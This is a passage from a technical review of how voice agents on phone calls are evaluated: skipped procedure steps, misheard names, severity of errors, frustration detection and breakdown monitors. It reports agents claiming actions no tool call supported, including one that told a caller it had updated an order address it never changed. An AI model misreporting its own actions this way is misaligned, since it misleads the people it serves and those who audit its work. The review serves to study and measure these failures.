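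Each of these two results for the freeze rests on a single scenario, and the 33 calls behind it are not fully independent, because all the agents had the same instructions and six of the eleven used the same language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Newer models may resist better. Meyer and colleagues also describe the rule in two ways, as freezing the card first and as offering to freeze it. If a caller declines the offer, an agent that then orders the replacement breaks the first version of the rule but follows the second, so a company that writes such a rule should specify what happens when the caller says no.

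The researchers also searched the judge's explanations for cases where an agent's words didn't match its actions, and found at least 27 across 10 of the 11 agents. In 14, the agent claimed something that no tool call supported. In four, it contradicted the result it had just received, and in nine, it announced something too early or misdescribed the state of the account. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement and ordered a new one, but the log contained only the new order. These cases make up about 2% of the 1,290 conditions that the agents failed. The researchers counted only explicit mismatches, so the true number is probably higher.

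The pass rates probably overstate slightly how well the agents followed the procedure, because 81 of the 100 scenarios had only one condition, and an agent could meet it and still skip a step that no condition covered. The judge was a single language model, and Meyer and colleagues had no human verdicts to compare it with. The agents' scores also varied between runs, by 17 points for the weakest, so the ranking near the top is not very informative. Three agents that shared a language model and a speech synthesiser had pass rates between 69.3% and 71.0%. Replacing all the models inside the Pipecat agent cut its pass rate by 28 points, although part of the drop came from calls in which the new speech synthesiser failed to start.

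Callers won't reliably report these mistakes. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), the harder follow-up, simulated callers often accepted incorrect outcomes.

### Misheard names and false confirmations

The conditions in VAmoS Bench mostly concern what the agent did with information it had. Ray and colleagues looked at where voice agents first go wrong. From their τ-Voice results, they took tasks that two text models had completed but most voice agents had failed, either with clean audio or only when the audio included accents, noise and interruptions. Two people labelled the first critical error in each of the 91 failed calls, agreeing on 84% and settling the rest by discussion.

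The agent was at fault in 77 of the 91 calls. In the other 14 the simulated caller had caused the failure. The agents' errors were of these kinds:

| Type of error | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Logical: wrong action, wrong data or a lost thread | 13 | 16 |
| Misheard words | 10 | 16 |
| Invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Failed to respond | 1 | 4 |
| Ran out of time | 4 | 1 |

Logical errors are the most common kind even with clean audio, so better speech recognition alone would not fix these agents. But calls most often got stuck at the identity check, where the agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, as the agents were instructed to ask them to do. The sample contains only failed calls on tasks that are hard for voice agents, so it can't show how often voice agents fail in general.

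Newer models still have the problem. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested four setups of voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 200 short calls in which the agent had to collect a missing detail and store it exactly. A text agent completed all 200. In the three setups analysed for errors, the voice agents' first version of the detail was wrong 42% to 69% of the time. They often checked these wrong values with the caller, but ended up with the right value in only 24% to 37% of the cases they checked, even though the simulated callers spelled accurately and corrected every mistake. Agents sometimes insisted on the error or replaced it with another invented value. Half of the details were deliberately difficult. The agents stored dates correctly under all three sound conditions 60% of the time, but medication names only 2% of the time.

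With instructions on exactly when to ask for spelling, read the value back and correct it, the agents raised the share of calls they got right under all three conditions by 14 to 31 points, but each call took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

A reviewer cannot catch a misheard detail by comparing the transcript with the log, because if the speech recogniser writes down the wrong digit, both contain the same error. The reviewer has to check the recording or find other evidence, such as a lookup that found the right person. A read-back is weaker evidence than it seems, since the caller may have corrected the agent and the agent may still have stored the old value. The test should be whether the stored value is the one the caller last confirmed.

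Ray and colleagues print one failed call in full, and it contains several of these problems. A simulated customer wanted to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw, which was too hard for her child, for the easiest one available. She also wanted to correct her address on her profile and all her orders. Her requests required four changes in the shop's system: the exchange, the address on her profile, and the addresses on two orders.

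The agent began by looking up an email address that it had made up, before the customer had given any details. It later found her by name and postcode. It offered 500-piece puzzles and asked whether she wanted to exchange hers for one. She said yes, heard nothing for about five seconds, and moved on to the address. The agent never made the exchange. It corrected the address on her profile, and when she asked about her orders, it offered to update one of them. She agreed, and the agent said it had updated the address on that order, but the log shows no such change. The agent never mentioned the other order. She said that was all and thanked it. The call lasted three minutes, and the agent made one of the four changes.

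### Harmless, repairable or critical

Some deviations matter more than others. In the jigsaw call, the shop's policy required the agent to list the details of a change and get a clear yes before making it. The agent changed the profile address as soon as the customer corrected it, without asking again. This broke the procedure, but the address was right and the customer had dictated it herself.

Three questions are enough to sort most deviations.

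1. *Was it authorised?* The right person must have asked for it or agreed to it, and the procedure must allow it. If not, treat it as a critical error, even if someone could reverse it. The person on the line may not be the customer, so the agent can't put things right with their help. Baali and Raj (2026), in *Inquesto Score*, take the same view and give an account change before verification the highest of their five severity levels.
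2. *Can somebody still undo the harm?* If not, it is a critical error. An agent can cancel a booking but can't take back a disclosure.
3. *Does a later step depend on it?* If so, the deviation is repairable as long as the agent can go back and fix it before reaching that step or losing the caller. After that it is a critical error. If nothing depends on it, it is harmless.

Applied to the calls in this section, the questions give these results:

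| What the agent did | What decides the matter | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the profile address without a final yes | The customer had dictated it, and it was correct | Harmless |
| Sent a wrong tracking number, which the courier's system rejected | The agent can ask for the number again | Repairable |
| Never asked about an active prior authorisation | The clinic needs the answer, and only the insurer can give it | Repairable until the call ends, then critical |
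| Replaced a stolen card without offering a freeze | The old card still works | Repairable until someone uses the card, then critical |
| Announced a change of address that it hadn't made | The customer stops asking, and her order goes to the old address | Repairable until the order leaves, then critical |
| Told an unverified caller which detail was wrong | Nobody authorised it, and the caller now knows | Critical |
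| Mentioned a debt to someone other than the debtor | Nobody authorised it, and the law forbids it | Critical |

Several of these errors get worse with time, which is easy to overlook in a review after the call. When the Infinitus agent moved on from "one in process", one more question would have repaired the damage. Once the employee had hung up, somebody would have to phone the insurer again, and Infinitus's calls can take an hour. The reviewer should therefore record both when the agent made the mistake and when it could last have corrected it.

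It is better to classify each possible skipped step when writing the procedure, because reviewers may not know what happens to the information after the call. Someone who uses the results, such as a clinic's billing clerk, can note what goes wrong if each step is missing and how long there is to fix it. Steps that nobody can explain may not need a test.

The same notes identify the steps that the agent should check before acting. *Think Before You Act* checks actions that are hard to reverse, namely bookings, cancellations, changes to settings, and handing the customer over when the agent gives up. Code compares the proposed action with the records, a second model answers questions about the conversation, and the agent gets a limited number of chances to revise. In tests on typed telecom support, the share of tasks that agents completed in all three attempts rose for all eight models, by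 an average of 16.9 percentage points. In tests on airline bookings, four models improved and two got worse. The software lets the action through once the agent has used up its revisions, so it reduces critical errors but does not rule them out.

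## Recognising a frustrated caller

Callers often can't tell that an agent has skipped a step or stored a wrong digit, but they do notice when it keeps them from getting what they want. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues at Telepathy Labs use a definition from psychology, in which frustration is the emotional state that results when an obstacle prevents someone from satisfying a need. A caller can be frustrated without complaining, and in the team's data hardly any frustrated callers swore at the agent or insulted it.

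### Signs in the words and the voice

Repetition is the most useful sign of frustration in a caller's words. In one example from Telepathy Labs, a caller says they can come only after 6 pm because of work, but the agent misses this and suggests the next free slot. The caller has to explain again, but says nothing openly negative. The company's callers repeated themselves in about 8% of their turns, compared with 2.1% in EmoWOZ, a collection of conversations that researchers staged in a laboratory. Real callers also often asked to speak to a person, which the laboratory participants almost never did. Someone who needs an appointment loses something when the agent fails, while a participant can accept the mistake and go on to the next task.

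*TRACE* (2026), which deals with text agents, lists some related signs: the user corrects the agent with words like "I meant", rephrases a question, or abruptly changes the subject, perhaps because they have given up.

A short answer by itself is a weak sign of frustration, because most answers on task calls are short anyway. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied an agent from the company Ufonia that phones eye patients for follow-up. About 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long. In 24 calls where one annotator labelled all the patients' turns, the annotator marked 6.7% of the one-word turns as frustrated, compared with 16% of the longer ones. A caller who switches from sentences to single words may still be losing patience.

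Miah and colleagues write that people swear less in professional settings, so Infinitus often has to rely on tone or cadence to tell that an insurance employee is frustrated. In *Prosody-Based Automatic Detection of Annoyance and Frustration in Human-Computer Dialog* (2002), Ang, Dhillon and colleagues studied 837 phone calls in which people arranged imaginary trips with experimental systems. Annoyed callers spoke more slowly, drew out their vowels, and raised their pitch and their voices. Over-careful pronunciation was not a useful sign, since people often speak that way to a machine without being annoyed.

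Ang and colleagues compared each caller's voice with how that caller normally sounded. A baseline from the first five utterances worked nearly as well as one from the whole call, and callers were rarely frustrated that early.

Many callers also keep their feelings to themselves. In *How to find trouble in communication* (Batliner, Fischer and colleagues, 2003), people made appointments with what they believed was a computer, though a person was controlling it. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they had been slightly frustrated at first and then really annoyed, but had not tried to show it because they thought nobody was there to see it.

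Each sign also has ordinary explanations, so a reviewer should look for several together:

| Sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| The caller repeats or rephrases a request | The line dropped a word |
| The answers become shorter | The agent has moved on to yes-or-no questions |
| The caller asks for a person | The matter needed staff from the start |
| The caller speaks more slowly or loudly | The caller is reading out a number, or the room is noisy |
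| The caller hangs up | The doorbell rang |

### The Telepathy Labs study

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues wanted to know whether software could recognise frustration from the words alone. They took one week of calls to a system their company was already running for customers and kept those with more than one turn. Of the resulting 555 calls, the agent negotiated an appointment time in 270 and acted as a receptionist, trying to route the caller to the right person, in 285. They chose these two kinds of call because callers were particularly likely to become frustrated in them.

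The three experts who labelled the calls reached an agreement of 0.48 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that allows for the agreement that several annotators would reach by luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over the calls. Pₑ is the share that would agree if the annotators assigned labels at random in the same proportions. As with the scores for the Japanese chats, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

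The detectors' scores imply that about a third of the 555 calls were frustrated. If the experts used the label that often, two random labels would match about 56% of the time (0.33² + 0.67²). A kappa of 0.48 then means that any two experts agreed on about 77% of the calls, because (0.77 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.48. They settled their disagreements afterwards.

That level seems typical of the task. The students who labelled the calls for Ang and colleagues reached 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.47, and more training didn't help. The annotators in the Ufonia study had higher agreement, with pairwise kappas between 0.67 and 0.78, but they could mark a turn as inconclusive, and the researchers left those judgements out of the calculation.

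Hernandez Caralt and colleagues then compared five kinds of detector:

- **Keyword matching**, which the company was using at the time, looked for swearing, insults and words for negative emotions.
- **A sentiment model** sorted text into positive and negative.
- **Two emotion models** sorted it into categories such as anger, disgust or dissatisfaction. One had learned from EmoWOZ and the other from more general text.
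- **Features from breakdown detection** measured, for example, how similar each of the caller's turns was to the one before, how much the agent repeated itself, and how long the call was. A simple statistical classifier turned these into a verdict.
- **Two large language models**, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, read a description of frustration, a description of the agent's task and the conversation. Some versions of the prompt also included two worked examples.

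The table gives precision and recall for the frustrated calls. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for the frustrated calls and the F1 score for the others.

| Detector | Text it read | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Caller's turns | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment model | Last turn | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment model | Whole conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
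| Emotion model, EmoWOZ | Last turn | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Emotion model, EmoWOZ | Whole conversation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Emotion model, general | Last turn | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Emotion model, general | Whole conversation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Breakdown features | Whole conversation | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Whole conversation | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | Whole conversation | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
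| Llama 3.1, no examples | Whole conversation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, two examples | Whole conversation | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Keyword matching never raised a false alarm, but its scores are consistent with catching only one of roughly 180 frustrated calls. Its macro-F1 is still 0.41 because it classified every calm call correctly, so recall is more informative here.

The classifier using breakdown features detected frustration better than the sentiment and emotion models, even though its features contain nothing about emotion. The comparison slightly favours this classifier, because the researchers fitted it to this kind of data and used the other models unchanged. Still, the result suggests that the course of a task call is a better sign of frustration than the emotional tone of the words.

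The language models did best, but their precision depends on how many callers are frustrated. GPT-4o, given no examples, flagged 96% of the frustrated calls and 17% of the others. A third of the calls were frustrated, so about three in four of its flags were correct. If only one caller in ten were frustrated, the same error rates would mean that only about 39% of flags were correct. A company should therefore measure precision on an ordinary week of its own calls before letting such a detector interrupt anyone's work.

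### Why the whole conversation helps

When the language models saw only the caller's last turn, their macro-F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.75. The last turn may be just "no" or "after six", and only the earlier turns show that the caller is saying it for the third time. The annotators had also labelled whole conversations, so a model that read only the last turn could miss the frustration of a caller who was frustrated in the middle but calm at the end.

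The sentiment model did much worse with the whole conversation than with only the last turn, wrongly flagging 89% of the non-frustrated calls as frustrated. One reason is that the agent often says "I'm sorry" or "I apologize", which a sentiment model can mistake for a sign that the caller is frustrated. The language models and the breakdown features handled apologies better.

Every method had trouble with ordinary refusals. A caller looking for an appointment may say "no" to four time slots in a row without any annoyance, which looks much like a caller rejecting everything the agent says. The language models were prompted to expect some back and forth, but they still raised false alarms on long negotiations. The emotion models were also too sensitive to sounds such as "uh" and "ah". The language models did poorly on calls of up to three turns, which often contain too little to judge.

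The study dates from November 2024, and both language models are now old. Newer models may well handle long negotiations better, but they can't detect in a transcript what the caller expressed only through tone of voice.

### What the voice adds

Michael and colleagues studied how to recognise frustrated callers with some models from 2026, using 714 patient turns from 30 of Ufonia's calls. In one call, the patient said "No." twice, eighteen turns apart, and the two turns are identical in a transcript. The annotators, who could hear the calls, labelled only the second as frustrated. It came as the agent began to recite a summary.

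The set contained 39 one-word turns in which the caller was frustrated. The researchers gave each turn to five language models, once as text and once as sound. From the text, each model caught only three or four of the 39. Of the turns that two of the stronger models confidently judged calm, 13.0% were actually frustrated when the models worked from text, compared with 6.9% when they worked from sound.

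Audio did not reliably help, however. When prompted to attend to tone and pacing, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 turns but also raised 77 false alarms, so fewer than one in four of its flags on one-word turns were right. With a neutral prompt, it caught only four. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash caught four even when the prompt asked about tone. In a few cases, a model described the patient as calmly saying "yeah" or "hello" when the patient had said "no".

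Including up to six of the patient's previous turns with the transcript raised accuracy by only about two points. This is compatible with the Telepathy Labs result because that study labelled whole calls, whereas this one labelled single turns. You can tell from a whole conversation that the caller had reason to be frustrated at some point, which is enough to label the call, but not which "no" was said in annoyance.

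In six of the Ufonia calls, researchers tested whether models could detect the first turn that annotators had labelled as frustrated. The models caught two of the six from the text, and in both the caller put the frustration into words. One said "You misunderstand" and the other asked whether the agent would keep repeating itself. The models caught three or four from the audio. Six calls are too few to estimate detection rates, but they illustrate how a monitor that reads only transcripts can miss the start of a caller's frustration.

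Mild frustration in a voice is hard for both people and audio models to detect. For *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) made 1,412 recordings with synthetic voices. Each of 353 requests came in four versions, which combined neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. Ten listeners judged the voice correctly 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the wording was neutral, the eight audio models tested labelled at most 3.1% of the frustrated voices as frustrated. Seven of them recognised actors' strong anger in 73% to 100% of recordings, and all eight detected frustrated wording fairly often. A company that tests a detector on recordings of actors may therefore get an excellent score without learning much about how well it detects polite irritation in real calls.

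Some of the information about frustration does reach the models. Luo and colleagues could examine the internal calculations of two of them, and a simple classifier could use these to tell the frustrated voice from the neutral one in about two out of three pairs, but the signal had faded by the time the models answered.

A model may also identify a feeling and then not act on it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial voice systems on distress, fear and sarcasm rather than frustration. In one scenario, the agent was an emergency dispatcher calling back a person who was in tears but insisted that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in every run, although three of them could reliably identify such feelings when asked directly. A separate program that checks for frustration may therefore work better than relying on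 the voice agent to take it into account.

### Is frustration a breakdown?

Infinitus counts the caller's frustration as one of its three grounds for human intervention. The best reason to include it is that it covers calls the other two miss. An agent may follow the procedure and make no critical mistake, but still frustrate the insurance employee by answering slowly and repeatedly getting small things wrong. If she hangs up, the conversation ends before the clinic gets its answer.

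However, a caller's frustration may have nothing to do with the agent. Some of Telepathy Labs' callers were frustrated because no suitable appointment was free, and a person who takes over has the same calendar. Annotators also agreed only moderately on which callers were frustrated, so if a company counts every frustrated caller as a breakdown, its breakdown rate will depend partly on who does the labelling.

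Batliner and colleagues wanted a call-centre system to pass frustrated callers to a person before they became angry enough to hang up. They first tried to recognise anger in the voice, which worked for actors but became less reliable as the speech became more realistic. They therefore proposed looking for "trouble in communication" instead of particular emotions, combining the voice with other evidence such as repetition. The good performance of Telepathy Labs' breakdown features supports this approach.

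Frustration can be an early sign that a caller will hang up, but it often appears some time after the agent's mistake. Callers in the travel study became more frustrated after system errors. In Alibaba's text chats, too, Wang and colleagues found that escalations for frustration often came only after it had built up. Some errors cause no frustration. For example, the invented bank customer who was never told about her recent payments thanked the agent.

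Others treat the caller's feelings as a matter of service quality. Baali and Raj's list of failures includes causes of frustration rather than frustration itself. They measure these from the recording, so they don't have to guess what the caller feels. If the agent talks over the caller once, the experience is degraded but the call doesn't fail. The call fails if the agent takes more than three seconds to reply or talks over the caller in at least a third of its turns. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a scoring form with an item on whether the customer was clearly dissatisfied or frustrated at the end, and a separate item on whether the agent avoided helping.

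There is a strong case for treating frustration and task failure separately, because a caller's mood can be a poor guide to the result. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel rated how satisfied simulated customers were with the agents that served them. The agents failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations rated as satisfied and 57.3% of the whole sample, so dissatisfied conversations must have failed about as often as satisfied ones. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, 54% of the calls that the simulated caller considered successful had failed, and callers with an angry persona got their tasks done about as often as calm ones. But simulated customers lose nothing when a task fails, and the angry ones were following instructions rather than reacting to the agent. Frustration that an agent causes in a real caller may be a better guide to how the call is going.

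Someone supervising live calls needs to know whether a person could remove the obstacle that is frustrating the caller. If the caller can come only after 6 pm and the agent keeps offering afternoons, her frustration should count as a breakdown, because a person would understand her and look for an evening slot. If the agent has understood her but every evening is full, the problem is service quality, unless staff can do something the agent can't, such as opening an extra slot. The caller may sound equally annoyed in both calls, so a reviewer should record the obstacle as well as the frustration.

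## Detecting a breakdown while the call is running

The frustration detectors from Telepathy Labs take whole conversations as input. A detector that alerts a person during a call has only the turns so far, and its alert is useful only if the person can still help. It also runs on every turn of every call, including those that go well, so the cost per turn matters. Some detectors cost almost nothing per turn, while a large language model can cost a cent.

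### Rules

The cheapest detectors are rules that somebody writes by hand. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Identifying Breakdowns in Conversational Recommender Systems using User Simulation*, tried out three of them on a chatbot that recommends films. They flagged a conversation if:

- the software reported an error;
- the chatbot did the same thing three turns in a row, in nearly the same words;
- the conversation took a step that was missing from a diagram of permitted steps, for example when the chatbot described a film that the user had just turned down.

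Bernard and Balog chose three turns because an agent may have to repeat a question after a misunderstanding but shouldn't keep doing so. They admit that the number is arbitrary. In one test chat, the chatbot said twelve times in a row that it couldn't help. They applied the rules to simulated chats that had already ended, but software could apply all three rules during a call because none of them depends on later turns.

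The diagram of permitted steps resembles the graphs that Balaji and colleagues drew for procedures, so the same rule could flag a skipped or misplaced step during a call.

Software can detect many breakdowns on the phone by timing the speech, as Baali and Raj do in their checks for slow replies and interruptions. Across the 13 agent set-ups they tested, 33% of the failed calls failed only because of these audio events, so a monitor that read only the transcripts would have passed them. The agent that scored highest on their reliability measure before they counted the audio events fell from 66 to 26 afterwards, because most of its calls contained a reply that took longer than three seconds. They measured this on recordings, but software can also time a silence during a live call.

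A supervisor can also see why a rule raised a flag, for example because the agent has asked for the member number three times. But a rule finds only the problems its writer thought of. An agent built on a language model may ask for the number in different words each time, and a rule that looks for near-identical wording will miss the repetition. Rules also work badly when people don't follow the script. In the film tests, many of the flags for forbidden steps were caused by the simulated user, which might accept a recommendation while the chatbot was still asking about its tastes. Real callers also answer questions before the agent has asked them.

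### Classifiers that read the transcript

A classifier learns from past calls which patterns tend to end badly. Somebody usually has to label those calls turn by turn, which is slow. Baidya and colleagues avoided this by training a small detector on nothing but how each conversation ended. After every turn, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, converts the conversation so far into a list of numbers.
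2. One network uses the numbers to estimate the chance that the conversation will fail. In training, it treats every opening stretch of a failed conversation as an example of failure, even if the stretch contains only greetings.
3. Another network, which has learned which turns tend to account for failures, picks out the strongest evidence so far.
4. A further network combines the estimate with the evidence to give a probability of failure.
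5. A trigger raises an alert or waits for another turn. The company can set how much accuracy matters compared with speed, and it can change the setting without training the detector again.

On BETOLD, the Telepathy Labs phone calls, a program that always predicts success would be right about 67% of the time. The detector was 80.8% accurate at its most accurate setting, and GPT-5.2, prompted to estimate the chance of failure, was 72.7% accurate. Using only the estimate from step 2 gave 68.9%, hardly better than always predicting success. Using only the evidence from step 3 gave 81.1%, but required waiting much longer, and an alert near the end of a call leaves little time to save it.

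The small detector took 37 milliseconds per turn and cost less than a thousandth of a cent. GPT-5.2 took 2.9 seconds and cost about a cent. Monitoring a 105-turn call would cost about a dollar with GPT-5.2 and less than a tenth of a cent with the small detector. A delay of 2.9 seconds doesn't matter much for alerting a supervisor, but it is far too long for checking a reply before the caller hears it.

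A detector trained on how calls end also learns from calls that ended for unrelated reasons, such as the caller's doorbell ringing. It can't learn to flag a skipped step if the callers in the training data hung up satisfied despite it. It also needs past calls, and Baidya and colleagues warn that a company may have to retrain parts of the detector when the agent changes.

### MultConDB, which also listens

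Infinitus wanted a detector that would find the exact turn where a trainer was needed. Miah and colleagues built one, MultConDB (Multimodal Contextual Dialogue Breakdown), and published it in 2024. Its input for each turn is who is speaking, the transcript, the intent the voice agent assigned to the words, and the recording.

1. *Turning words and sound into numbers.* RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers. Wav2Vec2, a speech model, does the same for slices of sound 25 milliseconds long, starting a new slice every 20 milliseconds. The software first cuts or pads every recording to 15 seconds.
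2. *Summarising the words and the sound separately.* One branch of the network handles the words and another handles the sound. Each looks for patterns across short runs of neighbouring slices or words and keeps the strongest, which gives one summary per turn. It then relates that summary to the turns before it.
3. *Summarising them together.* A third branch reads through the words and the sound in order, joins the two results and relates them to earlier turns as well.
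4. *Classifying the turn.* The last layers combine the output of all three branches and label the turn as a breakdown or not.

The whole process takes 0.06 seconds per utterance. To keep it that fast, Miah and colleagues gave the network only five turns of context, although more context usually gave better results. The calls have over 100 turns, so if the agent skips a question in turn 20 and the consequences appear in turn 80, the cause is no longer in MultConDB's input.

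The researchers trained the detector on 1,181 calls from August 2023, tuned it on another 338 and tested it on 170, which had 17,690 turns. They compared it with two detectors that read text but not sound, and with another that used both:

| Detector | Uses sound | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text LSTM, an older kind of network | No | 111 | 59 | 168 | 39.8% | 65.3% | 49.4 |
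| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | No | 89 | 81 | 50 | 64.0% | 52.4% | 57.6 |
| Multimodal Transformer | Yes | 94 | 76 | 54 | 63.5% | 55.3% | 59.1 |
| MultConDB | Yes | 124 | 46 | 64 | 66.0% | 72.9% | 69.3 |

Miah and colleagues published only percentages. If each call has exactly one labelled breakdown turn, the counts can be calculated from them, and every percentage corresponds to a whole number of turns.

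An F1 of 69.3 is good for this task. Only about one turn in 104 was a breakdown, so a detector that flagged every turn would have an F1 of about 2. The researchers also tried prompting Google's language model Gemini Pro with up to 32 sample calls. Its best average F1 was 40.3, and the score varied with the calls in the prompt. Gemini Pro had neither the recordings nor the agent's intents, and it is now very old, so this result doesn't show what a prompted model can do today.

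The test also doesn't show how much the sound helped. The Multimodal Transformer, which used sound, was only 1.5 points better than the best text detector. MultConDB did much better than both, but it also handles earlier turns differently, and the researchers didn't test it without sound.

Miah and colleagues then ran MultConDB on 94 calls from September 2023, some from updated versions of the voice agent. Its F1 was 71.2, and the reported percentages work out to 73 hits, 21 misses and 38 false alarms. The detector therefore still worked after at least one month of changes to the agent, although all of these calls had also broken down.

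### Flags in the wrong place

F1 gives the same score to a flag one turn early and a flag about forty turns early. Suppose a call breaks down at turn 61. If the detector flags turn 60, it has one false alarm and one miss, but the trainer arrives in time. If it flags turn 20, it gets the same score, but the trainer joins a conversation in which nothing is wrong yet. If the call has 105 turns and lasts half an hour, the breakdown is still about twelve minutes away. The trainer can wait while other calls go without help, or leave and probably be elsewhere when the call breaks down.

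For this reason, Miah and colleagues also measured how far each detector's first flag was from the breakdown. MultConDB's first flag fell on the right turn more often than any other detector's. The fine-tuned RoBERTa had the fewest first flags more than five turns away, but it also raised no flag at all more often than any other detector. In the September calls, MultConDB had a relatively high number of first flags more than five turns away.

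The first flag matters most because it brings in the trainer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which looks for the turn where a failed conversation or task went wrong, points out that the first flag is in the wrong place if a turn before the error passes the threshold, even if the turn with the error scores much higher.

Long calls make this more likely. MultConDB raised a false alarm on about one in 274 of the turns that weren't breakdowns. If its false alarms were spread evenly and independently, about one call in four would have one before turn 80. In a call as long as the 306-turn call at Infinitus, the chance of at least one would be about two in three.

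### How many flags would be right on ordinary calls

About two-thirds of MultConDB's flags in the test were right, but every call in the test had broken down. That share would probably be lower in ordinary use, where most calls don't break down.

In the test, the detector caught 73% of the breakdowns and raised 64 false alarms in 170 calls. At those rates, if a company ran it on 1,000 live calls and 100 of them broke down, it would catch 73 breakdowns and raise 376 false alarms, so only 16% of its 449 flags would be right.

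As with GPT-4o and the frustrated callers, the share of correct flags depends heavily on how common the problem is:

| Calls that break down, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, as in the test | 729 | 376 | 66% |
| 500 | 365 | 376 | 49% |
| 100 | 73 | 376 | 16% |
| 20 | 15 | 376 | 4% |

These figures are illustrative, and the number of calls that break down is invented. The calculation also assumes that each of those calls has one breakdown turn, that the detector catches the same share of breakdowns as in the test, and that a call that goes well produces as many false alarms as one that breaks down.

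That last assumption is the shakiest. Some of the false alarms in the test may have been reactions to trouble that was building up, or to a noisy line that later caused the breakdown, and a smooth call would have less of either. If calls that went well produced half as many false alarms per call as those that broke down, 1,000 calls with 100 breakdowns would produce 207 false alarms, and 26% of the flags would be right. If calls that went well produced none, there would be 38 false alarms, and 66% of the flags would be right again. The company can measure the actual rate only by running the detector on calls that went well, which the Infinitus data set doesn't contain.

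If 100 calls in 1,000 break down, the detector could raise only 73 false alarms for half of its flags to be right. That is about one false alarm in every 1,400 turns, or a fifth of its rate in the test.

### Language models as monitors

A large language model can detect breakdowns without any labelled calls, by following written instructions to judge the conversation so far. Mayr and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way on typed chats from the Japanese researchers' breakdown competition, which by then also included English chats. Adding a list of error types to the instructions raised recall on the English chats from 73% to 82% and lowered precision from 74% to 72%.

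The resulting F1 of 0.76 is lower than a program would get by flagging every reply. The published scores imply that about 66% of the English replies counted as breakdowns, which would give such a program an F1 of 0.79. On the Japanese chats, where about 47% counted, GPT-4o reached 0.83, compared with 0.64 for flagging everything. The model was much better at detecting a breakdown than at identifying its type. In a separate set of Japanese chats, at least one of the error types it named matched the annotators' choice in only 53% of the breakdowns, so a supervisor who receives such an alert should treat the stated reason as a guess.

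Accuracy results also depend on who sets up the test. Ghassel and colleagues report that GPT-4o was 81% accurate on the English chats. Mayr and colleagues ran GPT-4o with an earlier prompt by Ghassel's group, on what appear to be the same 1,950 replies, and got 65%, so a company can't rely on either figure for its own calls.

Language models can also be too lenient. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and three trained people score 242 retail and telecom conversations with voice agents. People and models largely agreed on whether the agent had wasted turns, but differed widely on whether it had reached the caller's goal after mishearing something. In one set of telecom calls, the main human scorer's average was 0.055 and GPT-4.1's was about 0.32. The people also disagreed with one another more on this measure than on any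 other, though they all scored the telecom calls low. The study compared averages, so it doesn't show how often a model and a person agreed about a particular call.

#### *Detect, Explain, Escalate*

Ghassel and colleagues trained a small language model to monitor for breakdowns, because calling a large one for every reply is expensive. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on the competition's chats. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote an explanation for each training example so that the small one would learn to explain its verdicts.

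The monitor correctly classified 81.5% of the English replies, above the 77.9% of the best earlier detector and close to the accuracy of much larger models. On the Japanese replies it scored 67.9%, compared with 76.7% for the earlier detector, a shortfall the researchers attribute to too little Japanese training data.

With no further training on BETOLD, the monitor was 67.2% accurate on it, 7 points better than the same model before fine-tuning. Always answering "no breakdown" would have been as accurate but would have caught no breakdowns. If a third of the test calls were breakdowns, as in the whole data set, the monitor's scores imply that it caught about 73% of them and that about half of its flags were right. Baidya and colleagues' detector did better with a much smaller model, probably because it was trained on BETOLD calls instead of casual chat. This is a reason for a company that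 has data from its own calls to train a detector on them.

#### Calibration

A monitor usually gives a score as well as a verdict, and a company has to know what the score means. The score is well calibrated if, among turns that get 0.8, about eight in ten are breakdowns. Ghassel and colleagues measured something slightly different, namely how close the model's confidence came to the share of annotators who saw a breakdown:

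MSE = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here N is the number of replies, cᵢ is the model's confidence that reply i is a breakdown, and pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose one of the two breakdown labels. If 24 of 30 annotators did, pᵢ is 0.8, and a model with a confidence of 0.95 has an error of (0.95 − 0.8)², or 0.0225. MSE is the average of these errors, so lower is better.

The monitor's MSE on the English chats was 4.9, which must be in hundredths, since no single error can exceed 1. This means the model and the annotators typically differed by about 22 percentage points. Before fine-tuning, the model's MSE was 9.1, or a gap of about 30 points. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest MSE of any model, 4.0, when its prompt included two examples on which the annotators had disagreed. Most other models were also better calibrated with two difficult examples like these than with two easy ones. Asking for the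 explanation before the verdict also made the models less overconfident.

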